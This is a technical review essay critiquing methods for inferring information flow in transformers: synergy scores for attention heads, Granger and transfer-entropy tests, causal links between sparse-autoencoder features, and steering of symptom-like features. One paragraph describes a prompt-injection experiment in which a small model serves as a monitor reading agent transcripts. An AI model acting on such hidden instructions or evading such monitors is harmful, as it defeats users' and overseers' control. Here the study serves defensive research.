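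The best predictors of a head were mostly in its own layer, where heads cannot influence one another at the same token. Heads in a layer predict one another because they all read the same residual stream, and training makes their key weights pick out overlapping parts of it. In OLMo-2 7B, the strongest predictors were almost all in other layers at the start of training, but most were in the same layer after 50,000 to 100,000 training steps.

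### Disrupting the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also removed heads one after another, either from most to least synergistic or in random order, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In all four models they tested, removing the most synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than removing heads in random order. They always gave the altered model text that the original model had generated, so the measured changes do not include the effects of generating different words.

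In a second experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter. The study charts these accuracies but doesn't state the values.

The third experiment trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, in which the model produces solutions and training rewards the good ones, updating the more synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half or the more redundant half. The effect sizes were about 1.4 and 5.0, respectively, measured by Hedges' $g$, which is the difference in average accuracy divided by the variation between runs, with a small correction for small sample sizes. With supervised training on worked solutions,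 the choice of heads made no significant difference.

An effect size of 5.0 can correspond to a modest gain in accuracy if repeated runs give similar results. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the gains would be about 0.8 points over random heads and 2.8 points over redundant heads. With five runs of each kind, an ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.04 for the comparison with random heads, and the evidence for the advantage over redundant heads is much stronger.

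These experiments are good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter to the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of their synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a random selection comes from the whole network, so the results could reflect a difference between layers. Comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. Heads with unusual norms may also have fewer close substitutes, which would make them harder to replace whether or not they integrate information.

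None of the experiments measured how one head responded to a change in another. Removing a group of heads and observing the output shows that the group influences the output, but the result would be much the same whether the heads acted on the output separately or passed information among themselves.

### The same scores on reasoning problems

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the decomposition to models solving ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They again used the norm of each head's output, treated each generated token as a time step, used a lag of one token and assumed that the data were normally distributed. They renamed persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation", and scored each head by the difference between the two.

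They first standardized each trace, which removes differences in scale but doesn't change the trace's memory, so two unrelated heads with a memory of 0.8 would still get a composition score of 1.02 nats. The formula in their appendix uses the same rule as the table above. They report no scores for traces from mismatched prompts.

In Qwen3-8B, the main model, composition was strongest in the middle layers. The strongest region was somewhat earlier in the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. High and low scores alternated across the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 3 12B had a broad, noisy pattern. The researchers count all of these results as support for an interior stage of processing. That is fair if they mean only that the outermost layers score low, which is a weaker claim than that there is a core in the middle layers.

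The profile also depended on which outputs were recorded. With whole layers of Qwen3-8B as units, composition rose gradually with depth when only the MLP outputs were used. Adding the attention outputs gave a more distinct peak in the intermediate layers.

A separate experiment suggests that these layers do represent abstract patterns. The researchers wrote sequences that followed the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier on sequences from one set of words to recognize the rule from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on sequences from the other set. The classifier worked best on the middle layers, where the identity of the last visible word was also harder to recover. The experiment does not show which heads act on which.

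Head ablations gave the same ordering as before. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when the most composition-oriented heads were removed first, less when heads were removed at random, and least when the preservation-oriented heads were removed first. Zhang and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but the randomly chosen heads still came from a wider range of layers than the composition-oriented ones.

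Unlike the synergistic-core study, theirs also includes a test of directed influence between layers. They intervened on a layer $s$ and measured the change in what a later layer $l$ added to the residual stream:

$$D(s, l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the later layer's normal contribution and $\tilde{\Delta}_l$ its contribution after the intervention. If the layer normally adds $(3, 4)$ and now adds $(3, 1)$, the change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so $D = 0.6$.

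They used four interventions:

- Skipping layer $s$ throughout measures its total influence on layer $l$. If the altered model writes different words, this includes the effect of those words.
- Skipping layer $s$ only while the model reads the prompt tests whether information from the prompt stage affects the tokens it generates later.
- Subtracting layer $s$'s contribution from the input to layer $l$, and recalculating only layer $l$, measures direct influence.
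- Making the same subtraction but measuring the change only at later, generated positions tests direct influence during writing.

In all four tests, the largest disturbances tended to come from the network's middle layers. These influences are causal, since a change in one layer produced a change in another. But $D$ can also be large because layer $s$ adds a large vector, or because layer $l$ normally adds a small one. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the content of layer $s$'s contribution.

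### An argument for measuring synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should use information decomposition to make claims about emergence precise. Their paper reviews existing experiments and adds no new recordings of heads. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They cite the synergistic core, which Rosas also worked on, as an example, although that study's scores concern the heads' own next norms and not whether the model's answers are correct.

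The best argument for the approach is that it distinguishes heads that duplicate each other from heads that are useful only in combination (synergistic heads). This would help a researcher choose ablations, since removing one duplicate may do nothing, while removing one head from a synergistic pair destroys the information they carry together. One testable prediction of the framework is that models trained to reason in writing should show less synergy within each forward pass, because they spread the work over many tokens.

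The supplement is more cautious than the main text. It recommends trying more than one lag and more than one definition of redundancy, comparing synergy scores with a suitable null model, and adding ablations before making causal claims about heads. It also warns that decomposing correlations does not by itself justify a causal conclusion, and that synergy in a system's behaviour need not come from a mechanism in which several parts interact. The main text nevertheless calls the core "causally necessary" for tasks that require integration, based on the ablations. The ablations show that disrupting the selected heads does more damage than disrupting others, which does not establish that the selected heads are necessary.

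### Proposals for directed measures

*MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) defines "transfer entropy" by intervention rather than by prediction from the past. It is the difference between the entropy of a network's output layer in a normal run and its entropy when an attention layer is masked. The aim was to find attention layers that could be removed with little loss. Because the measure relies on masking, it needs neither a time axis nor a correction for the output's own past. But it compares only the spread of the outputs. If masking a layer reversed the sign of every output, the entropy would stay the same and the measure would be zero, even though the layer had a large influence.

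*Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (Barham, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, proposes using transfer entropy to map information flows between the components of a transformer. According to the abstract, the dissertation also answers criticisms of transfer entropy and validates its use on transformers. The abstract does not specify a time axis, a signal or conditioning variables, and it gives no findings. The validation could be anything from recovering the connections of a toy network to matching ablations in a language model, and only the second would show that the mapped flows describe influence in a model of practical interest.

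The Mechanistic Validity project gives more detail. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* uses layer depth as time. It compares the variance of head $j$'s activation $k$ layers later under two predictions, and reports an arrow from head $i$ to head $j$ if

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(A_j^{\ell+k} \mid A_j^{\ell+k-1}\big) > \mathrm{Var}\big(A_j^{\ell+k} \mid A_j^{\ell+k-1}, A_i^{\ell}\big),$$

with an F-test across a collection of texts. Because head numbers are arbitrary, the supposed past of head $j$ is really the output of an unrelated head in the previous layer. Everything else in the residual stream remains a possible common driver, which the entry itself acknowledges.

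The numbering also undermines the entry's guidance that arrows in both directions between two heads come from a shared upstream cause. An arrow from head 5 to head 9 could run from head 5 in layer 3 to head 9 in layer 4, while the reverse arrow runs from head 9 in layer 3 to head 5 in layer 4. These are four different heads, so both influences could be real.

The project's proposal for screening arrows is better suited to a transformer and uses the conditional measure described earlier. Mechanistic Validity adds stability selection, which keeps only the arrows that appear in most random resamples of the data. The researcher then uses structural Hamming distance to compare the resulting graph with one obtained by intervention, and tests the most promising arrows with activation patching.

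The difficulty is the amount of data. The example command uses 40 prompts for each task. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 132 heads lie below the last layer. If each prompt supplies one observation, a linear regression on those 132 heads would fit a last-layer head's 40 values perfectly even if none of them influenced it. The researcher would need to use many more prompts, pool token positions or choose a small set of heads in advance.

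Similarity between heads makes this harder. If a head's output were as predictable from other heads as its keys are, only 24 per cent of the output's variance would be left for estimating the head's separate influence. A researcher would then need about four times as much data as for a head that varied independently.

The project also describes the program inconsistently. According to the entry on conditional information, it uses only observational data, but Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* describes the same script as measuring how perturbations to one component spread to others. Perturbing a component would be an intervention, so the scores would need a different interpretation. The entries contain formulas, commands and guides to reading the scores, but no results from a model. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* assess mechanistic claims that other researchers have published.

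The table compares the approaches, with the project's two tests listed separately.

| Work | Time axis | Signal | Conditioned on | Interventions | Results on influence between units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Generated tokens | Norm of each head or expert | Nothing outside the pair | Ablation, noise and training of groups | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated tokens | Norms of heads, MLPs and layers | Nothing outside the pair | Head ablation, layer skipping and subtraction | Between layers, by intervention |
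| *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* | None | Entropy of the output layer | Nothing | Masking of attention layers | From attention layers to the output |
| Barham | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | None in abstract |
| Mechanistic Validity, Granger test | Layer depth | Head activation | Same-numbered head one layer earlier | Recommended as a later check | None published |
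| Mechanistic Validity, screening | Layer depth | Component activation | All other possible influences on the target | Recommended as a later check | None published |

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* maps connections without starting from activation traces. It assigns a score, the coupling coefficient, to each of the billions of connections that the architecture permits between heads, MLP neurons and the input and output matrices. It found that attention heads communicate across many layers, so a Granger test over depth that looked back only one or two layers would miss such connections. The map could also provide a shortlist of directed connections to test, though a strong coupling does not establish that the model uses the connection on a given text.

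The most needed comparison is between scores from recordings and the effects of interventions on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculated both composition scores and $D(s, l)$ for pairs of layers in the same models, but compared only where in the network each tended to be high. With the same data, they could check whether pairs with high composition scores also have strong influence, among layers the same distance apart. The architecture already determines the direction of influence, so even a score that doesn't indicate direction could be useful if it predicted which pairs were strongly connected.

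## Published attempts on learned features

Two studies have gone beyond attention heads and published graphs with arrows between learned features. Song and colleagues inferred their arrows from a model reading ordinary text. Lee and colleagues recorded models answering questions about themselves over many rounds while steering one feature at a time. This difference in data matters more than the choice of statistics because it determines whether an arrow could represent influence at all.

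### Learning features and links together

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder first and look for relations between its features afterwards. Song and colleagues do both at once. They suppose that a layer's activation vector $x_t$ at token $t$ is a weighted sum of hidden concepts $z_t$, and that each concept depends on earlier concepts and on others at the same token:

$$x_t = A z_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{L} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t.$$

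Each column of $A$ is the direction of one concept. The matrix $B_\tau$ contains the links that act after a delay of $\tau$ tokens, $M$ contains the simultaneous links, which are not allowed to form loops, and $\epsilon_t$ is the part the links don't explain. DYNOTEARS fits a similar equation to series that are already recorded, but here the series must also be learned during training.

An encoder estimates the concepts, a decoder rebuilds the activations from them, and training minimizes

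$$\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_t \lVert \hat{\epsilon}_t \rVert_1 + \beta \Big( \sum_\tau \lVert \hat{B}_\tau \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat{M} \rVert_1 \Big).$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the absolute size of the unexplained part, which amounts to assuming noise with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The third pushes unnecessary links towards zero, as in the Lasso.

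### Whether the activations determine the features

A model like this is identifiable if no other set of features and links would produce the same activations. An earlier version of the study relied on a general theorem about hidden causes. In the conference version, Song and colleagues explain that the theorem does not apply to their linear model, because one of its assumptions cannot hold there. They give new conditions:

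- The noise must be independent between concepts and between tokens, and at most one concept may have normally distributed noise. Independent normal noise of equal variance looks the same after a rotation, so it would leave the directions undetermined.
- No concept's direction may be a combination of the others, and the matrix for the longest lag must be invertible.
- Disturbances must die away over time.
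- A concept with simultaneous effects must affect at least one concept that no other concept affects at the same token.

The second condition fails in the main experiment, which learns 3,072 features from activation vectors of 768 numbers. The earlier version argues that sparsity can compensate for this.

There is also a problem with the last condition, which is supposed to fix the features up to their order and scale. Take two concepts with

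$$z_{1,t} = 0.4z_{1,t-1} + \epsilon_{1,t}, \qquad z_{2,t} = 0.7z_{2,t-1} + 0.5z_{1,t} + \epsilon_{2,t}.$$

These satisfy every condition if the noise is suitable. Now keep $w_1 = z_1$ but replace the second concept with $w_2 = z_2 - 0.5z_1$. Substitution gives

$$w_{2,t} = 0.7w_{2,t-1} + 0.35w_{1,t-1} + \epsilon_{2,t}.$$

With a matching change to $A$, the new concepts produce exactly the same activations and leave the same noise. The simultaneous link becomes a lagged one, and the second feature's meaning changes. The absolute weights add up to 1.6 for the original concepts and 1.45 for the replacements, so the sparsity penalty does not favour the original concepts. The same substitution can remove all the simultaneous links from any model of this form. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the recordings which links are simultaneous and which are lagged without a further assumption, such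 as allowing no simultaneous links.

### Recovering links from simulated data

Song and colleagues first tested the method on data generated by their own equation. In a network of three concepts, it accurately recovered the concepts and both kinds of link, so training can find the original description even though another fits equally well. They then simulated between 128 and 1,024 concepts, with 50 million samples for each size. The average correlation between true concepts and their matched learned concepts was about 0.9 even at the largest size. Of two earlier methods, IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS could not handle more than 16.

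A correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence about the links, because the average correlation barely distinguishes the right features from the wrong ones. In the larger simulations, each concept received a simultaneous link of weight 0.5 from the one before it. If the lagged links are weak, features that absorb the simultaneous links, as $w_2$ does above, still correlate at about 0.87 with the true concepts.

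The next test used two collections of real text. Legal documents in one began with "APPEALS" and ended with "AFFIRMED", while the other lacked this pattern. The researchers picked the pair of features that responded most to the pattern and divided the coefficient linking them by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For comparison, they trained a standard sparse autoencoder and fitted a regression from its earlier features to its later ones.

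| Text | Song and colleagues | Autoencoder and regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The expected link clearly stands out in the legal text, but sparsity alone can also produce high scores. With 3,072 features, if 0.25 per cent of the coefficients (about 23,600 links) had the same value and the rest were zero, each of those links would score 20. A regression without a sparsity penalty spreads small values over the whole matrix, which makes a high score difficult to reach. Applying the same penalty to the standard autoencoder's features would show how much of the advantage comes from learning features and links together.

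### From "appeals" to "affirmed"

For the main analysis, Song and colleagues trained the model on one layer of Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They allowed lags of up to 20 tokens and kept the largest coefficient for each pair of features. One lagged link ran from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed", an order common in appeal court judgments. Others ran from nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" to nouns such as "brands" (0.81), and from official words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny" (0.99). The simultaneous links included one joining a feature for HTML tags to one for the content of HTML elements (0.16), and one joining a month to a full date (0.02).

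When the model reads a fixed text, links between features in the same layer cannot be influences inside the network. For example, setting the "appeals" feature to zero would not change the later "affirmed" feature.

The researchers describe the links as revealing "information flow pathways during text generation", which is too strong for recordings of a model reading the Pile. Elsewhere they describe the lagged links as dependencies on earlier tokens, which is reasonable if it means that the equation models how concepts follow one another in text, as one layer represents them. A standard autoencoder gives only a list of features, so a map of which ones tend to follow which could help a researcher interpret an unfamiliar feature or notice an unusual sequence. The features also perform about as well as a standard autoencoder's on common benchmarks.

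The map needs careful reading even as a description of text. All 20 lags contributed consistently to the link from nationalities to nouns, which Song and colleagues take to mean that such relations can span an uncertain distance. But the grammatical link in "Japanese brands" has a lag of one token, and one would expect an even spread if passages about foreign countries simply contain many words of both kinds. Song and colleagues also report that strongly linked features tend to be active on very similar prompts, which also suggests a shared subject. Some features have more than one meaning. Feature 2592 appears as a location in a court case, as "decision", as "research" and as the programming term "module", so an arrow into it could mean several things.

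Two simple checks would clarify what the links add. Fitting the same lagged equations to the words themselves would show whether the layer's activations reveal anything beyond word order. Replacing "appeals" in a document while keeping the later words would show whether the earlier word affects the later feature through attention in lower layers. If the feature responds only to the current word, "affirmed", the replacement will not change its activation.

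### Features that persist over tokens

Features also predict one another because many of them stay relevant for a long time. Luo and colleagues measured this persistence by projecting a layer's activation vector onto a feature's direction at various numbers of tokens after the feature fired. Suppose the projection averages 1 over all text, 5 when the feature fires and 2 ten tokens later. The feature's persistence at lag 10 is then $(2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$.

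Persistence fell with lag $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and about $\tau^{-0.9}$ in documents assembled from unrelated sentences. On these curves, 38 per cent of the persistence at lag 1 remains at a lag of 20 tokens in natural documents, compared with about 7 per cent in the assembled ones. Individual sentences are coherent in both, so most of the long-lasting persistence must come from the document's wider context.

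Past activations improve prediction only slightly when each feature's past can correct only that feature's own direction. In Pythia-160M, activations from one token earlier removed at most 0.89 per cent of the error left by a standard autoencoder. The figure for Gemma-2-2B was about 0.40 per cent, and it fell to 0.02 per cent for activations from 16 tokens earlier. With enough text, a significance test can still easily detect effects this small.

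Persistence varies widely between features. In the autoencoder with a learned memory for each feature, most features kept little of their previous value. One Pythia feature, which responds to the word "function" in JavaScript, kept 5 per cent per token. A Gemma feature for cosmology kept 92 per cent, so a single burst still lost half its strength in about eight tokens. Such a feature can follow a long passage only by firing repeatedly. The slowest-decaying features fired relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions. In sequences that joined exam questions from different fields, they identified the current subject almost as well as features chosen using subject labels.

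### What persistence does to a Granger test

Features that follow the same subject have a common driver with a long memory. Let $T$ be the subject, with variance 1, and let two features be noisy measures of it:

$$X_t = T_t + u_t, \qquad Y_t = T_t + v_t.$$

The noise terms $u$ and $v$ are independent at every token, and $v$ has variance 1. Neither feature influences the other. The table gives the log ratios from a Granger test with one lag, and the values they approach as the number of lags grows.

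| Memory of $T$ | Variance of $u$ | $X \to Y$, one lag | $Y \to X$, one lag | $X \to Y$, many lags | $Y \to X$, many lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.029 |

A longer memory makes the false arrows stronger. Adding lags weakens them but does not remove them, because $Y$'s own history gives a better, though still imperfect, estimate of the subject. In the last row, $X$ measures the subject more accurately than $Y$ does, and the test gives a much stronger arrow from $X$ to $Y$ than from $Y$ to $X$. A feature that tracks the subject well can therefore look like a cause of features that track it badly.

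Persistence also reduces the effective sample size. If two unrelated features each have a memory of 0.95, 10,000 tokens give an estimate of their correlation only about as precise as 500 independent tokens would.

A researcher could reduce these errors by including the slow features in both regressions to account for the text's subject. Repeating the test on shuffled documents would also help, since an arrow that disappears there depends on context beyond the sentence. Its disappearance would not prove the arrow false, because attention can also carry real influence between sentences.

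Luo and colleagues did intervene in one experiment, on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Gemma-2-2B acted as a monitor, reading transcripts of other agents' work. A classifier trained on the slow features at the end of the suspicious text still detected the injection better than the alternatives when applied up to 350 tokens later. They then asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred, and pushed its activations along a direction built from the slow features at the last token of the question. This changed the answer more than pushing along directions from other features.

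The push shows that the slow features' direction influences the answer. The researchers changed only the activations at the end, so the push does not show that the feature's activity at the injection influenced its activity hundreds of tokens later, which remains a prediction.

### Twelve symptoms over fifty rounds

Lee and colleagues studied a setting where one feature can influence another at a later step. They started from the network theory of mental disorders, which holds that symptoms such as guilt and low mood cause one another and can sustain each other in a cycle. They looked for similar cycles in twelve language models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with Qwen3-32B as the main example.

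They tracked six features related to depression and six related to mania, in opposing pairs such as guilt and lack of remorse. A standard autoencoder might not learn a feature for each symptom, so they trained theirs on labelled sentences, with a penalty for failing to recognize the symptoms. They measured each feature at four depths of the network and averaged the results. They could also steer a feature by adding its direction to the activations at every token the model generated.

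The models answered the 30 questions described earlier, such as "Do you tend to feel guilty when faced with an accusation?" For each question, a model saw only the previous round's answers to the other 29, so an answer could directly influence only answers in the next round, and the model could not copy its last answer to the same question.

The researchers steered one feature for the first 25 rounds, in only the four answers most closely related to it. Steering every answer would have pushed them all towards the same symptom and hidden any spread. They then ran another 25 rounds without steering. They repeated this ten times for each of the twelve features, which required 180,000 answers per model.

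### What steering adds to the inference

Steering one depression feature raised the others over the following rounds, and steering a mania feature raised the other mania features. The effects spread less between the two groups. Many features stayed active after the steering stopped. This is experimental evidence of influence that doesn't depend on a Granger test or any other causal discovery method. The researchers decided when to steer, so no common driver could have produced both the steering and its effects. Any effects that continued in rounds 26 to 50 must have passed through the written answers, since nothing else carried over.

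The researchers applied J-PCMCI+ to the steered rounds to break the overall effect down into individual links, treating each type of steering as a known context. Steering also helps here because it makes each feature vary for a reason unrelated to the others, much like the private noise that made some simulated neural networks easy to reconstruct. The method tested for dependence with a flexible nonlinear regression, at a threshold of 1 per cent. The researchers repeated the search on 1,000 resamples of the data and kept links that appeared in at least 70 per cent of them.

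The resulting graph had dense, mostly positive links within each group, including cycles, and few links between groups. It was denser in larger models, which may partly be because features were also more active in those models, and stronger signals make links easier to detect. Simple correlations between successive rounds showed the same two groups, so the causal search added little at this level of detail.

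The individual arrows are less certain than the overall spread. The researchers allowed links between features only from one round to the next, reasoning that each answer is generated without the round's other answers in context. But features can influence each other within a single answer. If steering low mood makes the model write that it feels sad and guilty, the guilt feature rises in the same round. The graph cannot represent this, and some of the dependence may appear as an arrow between rounds instead.

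The strengths of the arrows also come from a model of the recordings. Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each feature from its supposed causes, then measured how its prediction changed when they slightly altered one input. They call the result the average intervention effect, but they did not intervene on the language model. The estimate is accurate only if the graph is correct and includes every common driver, an assumption they acknowledge is strong and often hard to justify.

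### Symptoms, personas and coherent text

The steering experiments show that changing one symptom changes others, but not that the symptoms act on each other as the network theory describes. A language model generates plausible continuations of text, so after 29 answers from someone who sounds hopeless, it may write a hopeless thirtieth to keep the text coherent, or because it has taken on the persona of a depressed speaker. The instructions encourage this by stating that the model is capable of subjective experience and should describe it.

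Lee and colleagues consider "persona" too loose a term to yield testable predictions. They argue against semantic coherence by citing an experiment in which models read a history that expressed either a single symptom throughout or several, and were then told to respond normally. If models were merely maintaining coherence, Lee and colleagues expected the single-symptom history to be harder to override. It was in most models below 4 billion parameters, but in larger models the history with several symptoms was harder to override.

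This result is informative but depends on which history is more coherent. A speaker who is sad, guilty and pessimistic may be more believable than one who mentions guilt in answer to all 30 questions. A larger model might recognize the first speaker as a familiar kind of person and continue in that character. The researchers accept that their experiments do not cleanly rule out every alternative.

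The persona explanation can in fact be made testable. Suppose the model forms a single overall impression of the speaker from the previous answers, and this impression determines every feature in the next round. Guilt would still influence low mood, because changing the guilty answers would change the impression. But the links would all pass through one hidden hub. In a linear approximation, the effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ would be

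$$E_{ij} = a_i b_j,$$

where $a_i$ is how much feature $i$ contributes to the impression and $b_j$ is how strongly the impression affects feature $j$. If guilt raises low mood twice as much as it raises pessimism, every other symptom must do the same. A true network of symptoms has no such restriction.

A researcher could measure these effects without steering by taking a history from one of the later rounds, rewriting only the answers that express guilt so that they sound neutral, and running one more round. Comparing the twelve features with those from the unedited history would give the effect of guilt on each one. Repeating this for the other symptoms would complete the table of effects, which would also provide the missing check on each arrow in the J-PCMCI+ graph.
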